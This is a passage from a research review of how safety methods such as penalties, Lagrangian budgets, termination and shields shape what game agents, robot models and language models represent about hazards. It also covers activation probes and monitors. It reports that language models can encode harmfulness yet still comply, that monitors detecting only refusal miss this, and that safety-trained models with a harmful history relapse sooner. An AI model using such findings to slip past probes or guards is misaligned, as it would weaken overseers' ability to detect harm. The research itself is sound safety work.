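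An agent's results can differ between training and testing even when the environment stays the same. In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) tested eight algorithms on industrial planning problems such as scheduling power plants and managing inventory. They reported a gap when the final training result differed from the test result by more than 100 and by more than 30%. The table counts the reported gaps across eight environments. On-policy algorithms learn from the current policy's experience, while off-policy algorithms also reuse experience from earlier policies.

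| Algorithm | Type | Gaps in cost | Gaps in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | on-policy, penalty | 4 | 1 |
| FOCOPS | on-policy, constrained updates | 3 | 0 |
| CPO | on-policy, constrained updates | 0 | 0 |
| OnCRPO | on-policy, alternates between reward and cost | 0 | 0 |
| TRPOLag | on-policy, Lagrangian | 0 | 0 |
| SACLag | off-policy, Lagrangian | 2 | 1 |
| SACPID | off-policy, multiplier with a feedback controller | 1 | 1 |
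| DDPGLag | off-policy, Lagrangian | 0 | 1 |

Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that off-policy Lagrangian algorithms have gaps because the old experience they train on no longer matches the current policy. They attribute P3O's gaps to a penalty that adapts too slowly or becomes unstable. For FOCOPS and CPO, they argue that any differences mainly reflect limited reward rather than broken constraints. This explanation does not fit FOCOPS, because all three gaps they list for it are in cost.

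The counts have two limitations. The criterion ignores the direction of a gap in cost, so a gap does not necessarily mean that the agent caused more harm in the test. Two of the eight environments are versions of the same maintenance problem, with and without random machine failures.

The results still suggest that the type of safeguard is a poor guide to reliability. TRPOLag and SACLag both use a Lagrangian multiplier, but TRPOLag had no gaps while SACLag had three, and TRPOLag stayed within the harm budget in five environments while SACLag did so in only two. How an algorithm collects and reuses its experience may matter as much as how it penalizes harm.

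### Method, variety or visibility

None of these experiments compares a penalty, a harm budget, termination and a shield under the same shift, so any ranking of the four under changed conditions would be a guess. Kwon and colleagues came closest but did not test termination.

What an agent can observe limits what training can teach it. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which also uses the gridworlds, the agent observes only its own coordinates. Its input is the same wherever the lava is, so only the shield can respond to a new layout. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) hides the lava so that agents cannot apply what they learned about one hazard to another. A real hazard that a camera cannot detect creates the same problem.

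But agents also failed when they could observe the hazard, as the 2017 gridworld agents and the ShieldNN cars did. I think the variety of training levels best explains the results for changed layouts. Agents trained on one map failed badly, those trained on 1,000 small grids still made fatal mistakes, and those trained on 100,000 CoinRun levels apparently kept avoiding obstacles. These agents played different games and used different algorithms, so the comparison is only suggestive.

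Varied training helps less when the dynamics change. Kwon and colleagues' comparison agents trained under many different dynamics and had access to the current values, but most still lost reward or broke the constraints when those values moved outside the training range. The method mattered more than the variety, particularly whether a component that could measure its own errors kept running after training.

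## Reading hazards from the activations of game agents and robots

The CoinRun agents that ignored the coin still avoided obstacles, which suggests that their networks represented those obstacles. Behaviour alone cannot confirm this, but researchers can test it by looking for hazard information inside a network, removing any they find, and checking whether the agent starts running into the hazard.

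### Blinding a game agent to its hazards

Researchers ran this test on a CoinRun agent in 2020, and the result is still the most direct evidence that a game agent uses what it encodes about hazards. The agent had trained for about 2 billion steps on randomly generated levels. Like the agents that ignored the coin, it had no safeguard except termination.

The researchers looked for features in three steps:

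1. They measured how much each activation in a middle layer raised or lowered the critic's prediction. To do this, they scaled the layer's activations up from zero to their actual values and added up the effect of each one along the way.
2. They searched a few thousand frames for a small set of directions that could account for most of these effects.
3. They looked at the frames in which each direction was strongest and gave it a label, such as "buzzsaw obstacle" or "enemy moving left".

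They blinded the agent to a feature by changing the next layer's weights so that the layer no longer received the component of the activations along that feature's direction. This is the deletion used in amnesic probing, except that it is permanent. They then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused each failure. They also ran the original agent on levels where the buzzsaws were invisible.

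| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Blinding the agent to buzzsaws made it fail at them about 34 times as often. Its other failures hardly changed, so the blinding did not damage the network in general. Blinding it to enemies moving left also increased its failures with enemies moving right, probably because enemies can turn around.

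The researchers found these features through the critic, but editing them changed what the policy did. The policy and critic shared every layer except the last, so in this case a feature that affected the critic's output also affected the policy's.

The edit removed only part of the agent's ability to detect buzzsaws. It raised buzzsaw failures by 12.4 percentage points, about 39% of the 31.8-point increase caused by making the buzzsaws invisible. Repeating the procedure raised that share to about 50% at most before it damaged other abilities. The researchers concluded that the network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

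This fits the derivation for termination, in which the critic's target is lower before a hazard than after it. An agent can learn to represent hazards and use those representations without any penalty for harm. But the researchers didn't train any agent with a penalty, a budget or a shield, so we can't tell whether this agent learned more or less from termination than it would have from another method.

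The features were also sometimes wrong. The critic's estimated chance of success once fell from 94% to 85% for a single step because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. In another case, the agent jumped into a buzzsaw hidden behind a moving enemy. The network had no memory, so it could not represent a hazard that was not visible in the current frame.

Variety in training seems to affect an agent's internal features as well as its behaviour. The researchers trained further agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels. Two of them judged whether each feature responded consistently to one kind of object, without being told how many levels the agent had trained on. On average, they could interpret 20% of the features at 100 levels and 84% at 100,000. The judgements were subjective, and at 100 levels the share of interpretable features ranged from 4% to 53%. Still, an agent trained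 on few levels may lack clear hazard features, whichever method was used to make it safe.

### How far to trust a feature's label

Labels such as "buzzsaw obstacle" come from looking at examples, and they may not hold in other settings. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) applied the same tools to the CoinRun agent on levels with randomly placed coins. One feature had clearly responded to coins on ordinary levels, but on the new levels several features responded to coins together with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The coin also generally no longer raised the critic's prediction.

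Jacob Hilton, who had worked on the editing experiment, commented on that post that the new levels came from a slightly different version of the game. They lacked the small squares that show the agent's speed, so the shift was larger than jbkjr and Langosco may have realized.

Hilton also warned that a feature's strongest examples can be misleading. Every example chosen to illustrate a feature labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" contained a buzzsaw, but during play the feature often responded to platforms without one. This weakens any claim about hazards that rests on labelled examples alone. It does little to undermine the editing result, because the researchers apparently edited a different feature, labelled "buzzsaw obstacle", and the failure rates don't depend on how features are labelled.

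### What a robot's shield can see

A learned shield can only respond to hazards that its representation distinguishes. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested this on a real robot arm. Their shields used a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. One part, the encoder, compresses each observation into a list of numbers called the latent, and another part predicts how an action will change the latent. A classifier predicts from the latent whether a situation is safe.

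In one task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The ordinary policy left the pan where it was, so safety depended on the shield. A shield with both camera and infrared images lifted the pan in all 20 trials. A shield with only the camera failed to lift it in 85% of trials, and the wax overheated.

To find out what the observations revealed, Kim and colleagues estimated mutual information, the amount by which an observation X reduces uncertainty about the safety label Y:

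I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty before seeing the observation and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The second term is hard to calculate for images. But the average log loss of a probe, which measures how far its probabilities are from the true labels, can never be lower than H(Y|X) when averaged over all the data. This gives a lower bound:

I(Y;X) ≥ H(Y) − log loss of the probe.

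If the wax overheats in 20% of moments, for example, H(Y) is 0.72 bits. A probe with a log loss of 0.50 bits shows that the activations contain at least 0.22 bits of information about overheating, or 31% of the total. A better probe might extract more, so a low figure doesn't prove that the information is absent.

The researchers fitted linear probes to the encoders' output and divided each bound by H(Y). They did the same for a second task, in which the arm had to tilt an opaque bottle without spilling any rice it might contain.

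| Task and input | Share of safety information | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, camera | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Wax, infrared | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Wax, both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| Rice, camera | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Rice, touch | 0.221 | 0.838 | 0.687 |
| Rice, both | 0.968 | 0.995 | 0.988 |

Accuracy alone makes the camera look adequate for the wax task, even though a probe could get these scores by recognizing 97% of safe moments and only 28% of overheated ones, if about 15% of moments were overheated. The exact wax figures may not be reliable, since Kim and colleagues had 40 recordings for the probe and kept only a tenth of them for evaluation, but the gap between 0.221 and 0.801 is large enough that the conclusion probably holds.

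### Recognizing a violation and predicting one

The rice task shows why a high probe score may not be enough. The probe scored 0.988 because spilled rice is easily visible in a camera image. But the shield has to act before the spill, and the image doesn't show whether a closed bottle is full.

Kim and colleagues let the robot tilt a full bottle 50 times and recorded what each world model predicted for the movement that caused the spill. The camera-only model gave a spill less than a 20% chance in over half of these cases, while the model that also used touch did so in only one. Kim and colleagues call the wax problem an estimation gap, because the robot cannot tell whether it is breaking the rule now, and the rice problem a prediction gap, because the robot cannot tell whether it will break it soon.

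Anyone who probes an agent for hazards therefore has to choose whether to label the moments when the agent is in the lava, which tests recognition, or the steps beforehand, which tests prediction. A cost critic has to predict violations, so a probe trained only on violations in progress could miss much of what the critic has learned.

The researchers partly fixed the wax problem by training a new world model to reconstruct infrared images too, although it still received only camera images as input. The probe's share of safety information did not rise (it was 0.15), which makes sense because the camera images contained no more information than before. But when the model predicted 16 steps ahead, its F1 score for safe outcomes rose from 0.899 to 0.943. This score combines the share of its "safe" predictions that were correct with the share of safe outcomes that it recognized. With the new model,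 the shield lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

The extra prediction target seems to have taught the system that lifting the pan prevents overheating, even though it still could not measure the temperature. It lifted the pan earlier than the shield with an infrared camera, and at more variable temperatures. Kim and colleagues could not determine whether the latent had improved or only the predictions made from it. Either way, a probe on the encoder would have missed the change that made the robot safe. A cost critic might similarly change how an agent predicts the consequences of its actions without making the current hazard easier to decode.

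For the rice, they adjusted the shield's threshold instead. They used the 50 recorded spills to choose a threshold that should let through about 12% of spills. Both shields then allowed a spill in 14% of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, the shield that used touch let the robot pour in 60% of trials, while the camera-only shield let it pour in 18%. A shield can compensate for missing information by blocking more actions, so its safety record may hide how poorly it distinguishes safe actions from unsafe ones.

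### Three places to put safety labels

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how many safe actions a shield must refuse because of the representation it uses. The paper divides the latent and the possible actions into cells of similar cases. A shield that makes one decision per cell must block the safe cases in a cell to block the dangerous ones. The overlap is the percentage of safe cases that are in a cell with at least one dangerous case. If 60 of 100 safe cases are in such cells, the overlap is 60%, and the shield must refuse those 60 to avoid every recorded hazard.

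They tested this in a simulated maze where a planner steered a ball to a goal. In each episode, a block stood in a random place. The camera images showed it, but the separate readings of the ball's position and speed did not. The researchers compared three designs:

- They trained the world model without safety labels and then fitted a classifier to its latent.
- They added the prediction of safety labels to the world model's own training.
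- They left the world model alone and trained a separate encoder on the safety labels, much as Mani and colleagues had trained a separate network to estimate the distance to danger.

They set each shield's threshold so that the shield should accept 2% of all hazards. To test whether a latent encoded the block, they also made 600 pairs of scenes. The ball and the action were the same in both scenes of a pair, but the block's position made the action dangerous in one and safe in the other.

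| Where the labels enter | Overlap | Pairs distinguished | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the finished world model | 96–97% | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model's own training | 94–96% | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The first world model's latents retained almost no information about the block. The typical distance between the latents of paired scenes was about a hundred-thousandth of that between unrelated scenes. This result shows that training for another purpose can erase the trace a visible object leaves in a network. It therefore weakens one reason to doubt that safeguards produce different representations, which was that visible lava leaves some trace in almost any network.

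Adding labels to the shared network helped very little. This is the closest known parallel to adding a cost head to an agent's shared body, and it suggests that a second training target doesn't guarantee a clear representation of the hazard. The label loss had the same nominal weight as the original loss, and Mootz and colleagues did not report other weights. Position and speed may also have been enough to predict many collisions with walls, leaving less error that the network could reduce by learning about the block.

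The designs differed in more than their labels. The separate encoder used a different architecture and compressed each scene into 20 numbers instead of 192. The researchers trained it three times and each of the others once. The size of the overlap also depends on the number of cells. With twice as many cells for the latent, the overlap was 84–86%, 78–81% and 37%. The ranking stayed the same, but the experiment can't show that the separate labels alone caused that ranking.

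In another comparison, a classifier that read the complete state of the simulation, including the block's position, refused 25.9% of safe actions. The shield with the separate encoder refused only 16.1%, even though the full state contained all the information the shield had. The encoder had apparently put that information in a form that was easier to use.

All three shields accepted about 2% of hazards overall, but the first accepted 15.3% of those caused by the block, so a good average can hide a hazard that the network does not represent at all. However, 6% of the separate encoder's episodes ended in contact with a wall, compared with at most 1% for the other two designs.

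### Early warnings in robot models

Some robots now use vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually train these models to imitate demonstrations, without any of the four safeguards. The models may still contain information about danger or failure.

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) studied OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, on five simulated household tasks. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced its successes from 57 to 17 out of 100 episodes. Mahato and Ren then fitted linear probes to recognize the last steps before a failure. They counted choosing the wrong object, dropping one, making no progress or running out of time as failures, so the probes were trained to detect trouble with the task more than harm.

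They reported AUROC together with AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and AUPRC roughly averages it over all thresholds. A probe that guesses at random gets an AUPRC equal to the share of steps that come shortly before a failure. If a failed episode lasts 520 steps and the last 16 count as warning steps, that share is about 0.03.

| Test | AUROC | AUPRC |
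|---|---|---|
| Image partly covered, as in fitting | 0.972 | 0.352 |
| Camera image shifted, same probe | 0.689 | 0.062 |

The first AUROC is close to perfect, but the AUPRC shows that many alarms would still be false. With the shifted camera image, the AUPRC is only about twice what guessing would give. When Mahato and Ren set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from undisturbed episodes, the probe raised an average of 3.32 warnings in each of those episodes.

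Even the result with the covered image may be too favourable. The episodes used to fit and test the probe began from the same positions with the same random seed, so the probe could have recognized a familiar episode. The researchers also defined the warning period as 20 steps when fitting the probe and 15 when testing it. For comparison, they measured how much the robot's actions changed when the image changed slightly, and this measure did no better than chance. But they did not compare the probe with one fitted to the raw images, so we don't know whether the model's processing added anything.

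An alarm is only useful if the failure can still be prevented. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) therefore estimated a point of no return for each failed episode. They restored the simulation to earlier moments and let OpenVLA try four times to finish the task from each one. After the point of no return, at most 10% of attempts succeeded. The table shows the results for episodes not used to fit the predictor.

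| Alarm threshold | False alarms in successful episodes | Failures with an alarm in time | Typical warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Before the point of no return, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.79). Part of this performance may come from recognizing which task the robot was doing. OpenVLA succeeded in 12% of attempts at the hardest of the ten tasks and 80% at the easiest. I calculate from the success rates Rogers and colleagues list that a predictor given only the task would have an AUROC of about 0.70 over all 500 episodes. The two AUROCs come from different sets of episodes, but they are close enough that the predictor should have to beat this baseline.

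### Features for success and failure

Rogers and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. They hoped each feature would correspond to something a person could recognize. Of the 30 episodes in which feature 480 was strongest, 29 failed. In several of them, the robot arm had stalled beside a coffee pot.

Some of the other failure features are less convincing. All 30 of the strongest episodes for feature 467 came from the hardest task, and 29 of them failed. That task has a success rate of 12%, so about 26 out of 30 would fail anyway. With 2,048 features to choose from, a few will look this predictive by luck.

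Feature 480 also meant different things in different tasks. In one, it was active while the robot successfully held a mug near a microwave. Rogers and colleagues conclude that such features mark success or failure rather than cause it, but they did not change any feature to see whether the robot behaved differently. They also read the activations at the start of the language model, where the information may still be close to what the camera provides.

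### Seeing danger and moving towards it

Vo and Phung (2026), in *Beyond Behaviour*, looked at responses to actual harm. They showed three vision-language-action models 1,506 videos of household robots causing accidents, such as starting a fire or stabbing a person. For each frame, they measured how unusual the change in activations was compared with changes in calm frames:

Q = √ Σ ((δⱼ − μⱼ)² / σⱼ²).

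Here δⱼ is the rate at which activation j changed since the previous frame, and μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of that rate in calm frames. A high Q means the network's response changed unusually, but it doesn't mean the network classified the scene as dangerous.

Q peaked when the harm became visible, mostly in the parts of the models that process images and language, and less in the parts that generate actions. But accidents also involve sudden movement. When Vo and Phung compared frames with similar amounts of movement and change in appearance, the difference in the image and language parts shrank to about a third of its original size. In one model, GR00T N1.7, the language part still responded unusually after the harm appeared, even when they also matched the type of danger and the time within the video.

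They then estimated the danger's position in three dimensions and scored each model's first movement by dividing the reduction in distance to the danger by the length of the movement. A gripper that moves 10 centimetres and ends up 8 centimetres closer scores 0.8, and one that moves directly away scores −1. The models mostly moved towards the danger, except for X-VLA on one of the two sets of videos, where it moved towards the danger, away from it and sideways about equally often.

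The experiment cannot show that the models detected danger and ignored it. All the models had instructions to complete the household task, and the danger was often where the robot was already working. Without the same measurement on calm frames, we don't know whether the danger changed the movements at all.

### No matched comparison so far

These studies cover an agent trained under termination, world models with safety classifiers, and robot models trained without safeguards. Repeated searches found no study that trains matched agents, each with a different safety method (a reward penalty, a Lagrangian budget, termination or a shield), and compares their activations.

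A few studies come close in one respect, but none examines the agent's network. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compared agents with penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000, with shields added either before or after training. Agents that trained with a shield did better under it than those that received one afterwards, but the comparison covered only behaviour, as did Könighofer and colleagues' experiments with Snake. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the shield's decisions to users. Probing the networks of Wu and colleagues' four-legged robots might be the easiest way to start, because the robots already cover all four kinds of safeguard.

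### Controls for a fair comparison

If a probe scored 90% on a penalized agent and 80% on a shielded one, the difference in safeguards would be only one possible explanation for the gap, so a fair comparison needs several controls.

#### Untrained networks

The researchers should also probe a network with the same architecture and random weights. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) did this for 22 video games. The probes predicted facts about each game, such as the positions of the player and other objects. The table gives their average F1 scores.

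| Game | Always guessing the most common value | Untrained network | Network trained on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Berzerk | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Breakout | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

In Berzerk, a probe on an untrained network already achieves half of the possible improvement over guessing. If probes on four trained agents all scored 0.45 there, they would easily beat guessing, but the agents' safeguards would have contributed almost nothing to those scores.

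#### Raw input

For a fair comparison, the baseline probe on the raw observation needs to read a large enough area, because information about a hazard may be more spread out in the input than in the activations. When Bush and colleagues let their Sokoban probes read nine squares of the board instead of one, the score on the raw board improved significantly, but the score on the agent's activations hardly changed.

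#### Scrambled labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the control task and defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on the control task's arbitrary labels has a selectivity of 5 points, so most of its score may come from memorizing.

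For agents, it makes sense to scramble labels by episode, because neighbouring moments are so similar. *Refit the Probe* (2026) similarly swapped all the labels of one sequence with those of another, using networks trained on sequences. On one task, probes scored 50% with the swapped labels, the same as guessing, and almost 100% with the true labels.

#### Equal exposure to hazards

The agents need similar experience of hazards during training. Otherwise a penalized agent may encode lava better only because it has stepped in lava more often. A researcher could give every agent the same recorded examples of harm, or compare agents after the same number of violations instead of the same number of steps. But a shielded agent has no violations to match, and giving it recorded ones changes the method being tested. I think it is best to run the comparison both with and without the shared examples,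 because the difference would show how much of each safeguard's effect comes from exposure to hazards.

The probes also need equal data. If each agent generates its own episodes, the cautious ones will produce few moments close to lava. The researchers should instead record one set of observations and feed it to all the networks. For agents with memory, they would have to replay whole episodes.

#### Hazards that the probe has not seen

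The probe should at least be tested on new levels. Fitting it on one hazard, such as lava, and testing it on another, such as pits, would be better, to find out whether the network represents danger in general or only a particular colour. Pairs like those in Mootz and colleagues' maze are useful because only the hazard changes. The starting positions, seeds and tasks should also differ between fitting and testing, or be the same in the safe and dangerous cases, so that they can't explain the probe's accuracy.

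#### Changing the probed direction

*Lagged Coupling* (2026) tracked, over the course of language models' training, whether information was decodable and whether the models used it. Probes decoded it almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.990) from training step 1,000 onwards at every model size tested. But pushing activations along the probed direction had no effect on behaviour in 43 of 48 tests and did damage in four.

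An intervention can also fail because the edit is too crude. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that changing an agent's behaviour on difficult levels required a more precise edit than adding the probe's direction, which had been enough for Bush and colleagues on simpler levels. *Refit the Probe* argues that deleting one direction cannot show whether a network needs the information. For example, the CoinRun agent still avoided many buzzsaws after the edit. Researchers should therefore fit a new probe after each deletion to see what remains, and compare the deletion's effect with that of deleting a random direction of the same size.

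The measure used in the CoinRun experiment could also put all four safeguards on a common scale. It divides the increase in violations caused by an edit by the increase caused by making the hazard invisible, which gave 39% for the buzzsaws. For a shielded agent, this test has to run with the shield off, because a working shield would keep violations at zero whatever the edit removed. If the agent then steps in visible lava as often as in invisible lava, it has no avoidance for the edit to remove, and only the probe can show whether its network encodes the lava.

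## Language models: what safety training leaves inside and what monitors read

A language model has processed text about fires, fraud and poisons before anyone trains it to be safe, whereas a game agent usually starts with random weights and learns about lava, if at all, while it learns to play. In pretraining, the language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and predicting the words of a court report or an account of a chemistry accident well depends on knowing what harms people. Its activations therefore already represent concepts of harm when safety training begins. A safeguard does not have to create these concepts, but it may change them or how the model uses them.

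### Which safeguards have counterparts

| Safeguard | Counterpart for language models | How close it is |
|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | A lower score for harmful answers | Direct |
| Lagrangian method | Safe RLHF | Direct |
| Termination | Ending an agent's task at a violation | Partial, since a single answer is often a whole episode |
| Shield | A guard that blocks answers or tool calls | Close, but developers often add guards only after training |

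Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people rank harmful answers lower, RLHF works like a reward penalty, because harm and unhelpfulness lower the same score.

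Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF in 2023 to separate helpfulness from harmlessness. People judge the two separately, so one network can learn a reward r for helpfulness and another can learn a cost c for harmfulness. The language model is then trained to maximize r − λc, where λ is an adjustable Lagrange multiplier.

Suppose a detailed answer about drug doses has a reward of 8 and a cost of 2, while a vague answer has a reward of 4 and a cost of 0. At λ = 2, both score 4. The cost model has to distinguish the dangerous answer from the vague one, but the language model receives the same score for both. Similarly, a penalized reward critic can give danger and distance the same value. Since the cost model is a separate network, a probe for harm might work better there than on the language model that people use.

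Some training methods, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), have no critic. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The derivations about what a reward critic must predict do not apply here, so any pressure to represent harm comes from the choice of words. The model can also stop learning about harm from the scores. For example, if all eight answers to a prompt are refusals with a score of 4, none is above the average, so the model learns nothing from their scores.

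RLHF also usually penalizes the model for drifting too far from its starting behaviour, which should help preserve what it learned in pretraining. But a small change in a network's weights can change its activations a good deal. In a small GRPO experiment on arithmetic, the weights of a half-billion-parameter model changed by only about 0.03%, while the activations in its last layer changed by about 25%. Random weight changes of the same size had roughly a hundredth of that effect. The experiment did not involve safety training.

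### Filtering harmful data

Some developers remove harmful text before pretraining. Like shielding, this limits the learner's exposure to harm. But a shielded agent can still see the lava, and its critic may have to encode it because the shield changes the return there. A data filter removes descriptions of the hazard, so the model gets no signal that anything is missing. A shield can also keep blocking actions after training, whereas filtering happens only before training.

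If less exposure means less information, a model trained on filtered data should represent harm less clearly. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this. One-billion-parameter models were pretrained on different proportions of toxic text. As the proportion rose, the models' linear representation of toxicity became less entangled with other features. Models trained on more toxic text also wrote more of it before any intervention, but it was easier to stop them by intervening on their activations.

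A clear representation of a hazard helps a developer monitor or steer the model. But a developer who filters weapon-making instructions from the training data may want the model to lack that information, in which case a probe's failure to find it suggests the filtering worked. Whether filtering makes a model safer therefore depends partly on whether the danger comes from its tendency to comply with harmful requests or from what it knows.

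### Punishment and a direction for doing badly

*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026) studies what reward and punishment change in language models when the task has no connection with harm. The researchers trained several models to move through a maze of emoji, where a ruler gave a positive reward, a card index gave a negative one, and a receipt was neutral. They chose these three emoji because none has obvious emotional associations.

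Comparing the trained models' activations for moves that led to each kind of tile gave a direction for reward and a direction for punishment. When the punishment direction was added to the models' activations on unrelated tasks, the models reported negative states, kept going back on their own reasoning, refused requests and expressed uncertainty. Adding the reward direction had the opposite effects.

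The two directions were nearly opposite. The way the researchers calculated them could partly explain this. If a and b are the average activations for rewarded and punished moves, then a − b and b − a are exact opposites whatever the model has learned. The neutral tiles make the test less trivial, because the directions were still nearly opposite when the researchers compared rewarded moves only with neutral ones.

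Directions taken from maze-trained models had the same effects on models that had never been trained on the maze. In both kinds of model, they also distinguished correct from incorrect answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions, even among answers with similar confidence. Han and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning uses a representation that already exists, an estimate of how well or badly things are going for the system's goals. They call this functional welfare, but do not claim that the models experience anything.

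Under the theory of reward penalties, a network could have a single feature for how bad a state is, which would mix danger with other reasons for low reward. A language model seems to have something like this feature before any penalty. Penalizing the model for harmful actions might partly connect those actions to the existing feature instead of teaching the model what makes them harmful. A probe that found the feature might then respond to a failed calculation as well as to a dangerous request. The maze had no hazards, so this remains a prediction.

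The effects on this representation largely persisted when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy examples. The researchers did not train models with a harm budget, termination or a shield.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reviews this experiment alongside related ones and concludes that editing such representations reliably changes behaviour. One of its examples, a study of a "pain axis" by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, suggests a limit to what such edits show. Some prompts raised the model's activations along the axis, but the model never took the harmful option in response. It often did when the researchers steered the activations along the axis directly. A steering experiment, whether on the pain axis or the maze directions, can therefore show that a direction can change behaviour without showing that it does so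 under ordinary conditions.

### Harmfulness directions during training

Maruyama and Pace followed representations of harm through 39 saved versions of Olmo 3 7B, from the beginning of pretraining to the finished assistant. For each of seven kinds of harm, including violence, privacy violations and financial crime, they calculated

d = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts.

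They then scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along d. On test prompts from the same collections, the AUROC was about 0.9 or higher even for the earliest versions, including one near random initialization. A network that has barely started training cannot have learned much about harm, so the researchers changed the test prompts to find out what the scores reflected.

| Test prompts | AUROC near the start of training |
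|---|---|
| From the same collections as the fitting prompts | about 0.9 or higher |
| Same meanings, different words | about 0.6–0.8 |
| Harmful prompts against harmless ones with the same structure | about 0.5–0.7 |

The original scores depended heavily on individual words, which even an untrained network passes through its layers. Scores on the reworded prompts rose unevenly during training and were high in the finished model. The untrained-network control applies here too, and it matters more for language models than for most game agents because harmful requests so often contain telltale words. A prompt's form can also reveal whether it is harmful. When the researchers used harmless prompts with different phrasing and sentence structure, some of the high scores for early versions of the model returned.

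The seven directions stayed distinct throughout. They all overlapped with a general direction for harm, but privacy remained the furthest from it. The directions' positions relative to each other changed most between early and middle pretraining. They changed markedly again during supervised fine-tuning, when privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to the general direction. Safety training therefore seems to rearrange concepts of harm that the model already has. However, all the directions changed together, so much of the change may have been a general shift in the activations that was not specific to harm. Such a shift might also make a probe trained before fine-tuning fail afterwards, even if the model has lost no information.

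Maruyama and Pace also used directions from different stages of training to steer the finished model. Directions from after fine-tuning changed how often it refused much more than those from late pretraining, which had modest effects. The later directions come from networks more similar to the finished model, so they would probably fit its activations better even if fine-tuning had not made the model rely more on its representation of harm.

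Refusal is also an imperfect measure of whether a model represents a request as harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) that language models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A model can therefore encode that a request is harmful and still comply, much as an agent can encode lava and still walk into it. A monitor that detects only refusal would miss such cases.

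### The same refusals after different histories

In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared models that behaved alike but had different training histories. They started with Qwen1.5 models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each to answer safely, using 1,000 examples. They trained another copy to comply with harmful requests, also using 1,000 examples, and then gave it the same safety training. Afterward, both copies almost never complied with the requests in HarmBench, a standard test.

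To read the models' activations, the researchers took four steps:

1. They gave each model 800 harmful prompts, 100 for each of eight kinds of harm, and recorded its activations at four points in its answer.
2. They used a Jacobian lens, a method that converts activations from an intermediate layer into scores for the words the model could output, and kept the 20 highest-scoring words.
3. A judge, which did not know which model the words came from, decided whether each word was relevant to the prompt and whether it named a harmful goal, a means of achieving one, or something else, such as recognition of the hazard.
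4. They counted the words for harmful goals and means.

The previously exposed models had higher average counts at all three sizes. The largest gap was at 4 billion parameters, where the lists contained 0.106 more such words on average, or about one extra word in every nine or ten 20-word lists. In that model, the gap was close to zero in the first layer and reached 0.255 near the middle. Human reviewers confirmed 107 of the 110 explicit hazard terms they checked, so the judge's relevance decisions seem sound for explicit terms.

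A small difference in the words the lens found accompanied a visible difference in later behaviour. When Yang and colleagues trained both copies on the same new harmful examples, the previously exposed models started complying sooner. In one case, the lens found the word "phishing" while the model was refusing a request. After training on 200 harmful examples, the model used that word in an unsafe answer to the same prompt.

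The main comparison has two weaknesses. The exposed models had twice as much training as the others, so some of the gap may come from the amount of training rather than its harmful content. Each model's activations also came from its own answers, so differences in how the models worded their refusals could have affected the lists.

Still, this is the closest available thing to a matched comparison of safeguards in language models. It supports the idea that agents that behave the same way can differ internally. But both copies ended with the same safety method, so the internal difference came from their history of exposure.

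### Probes and text-based guards

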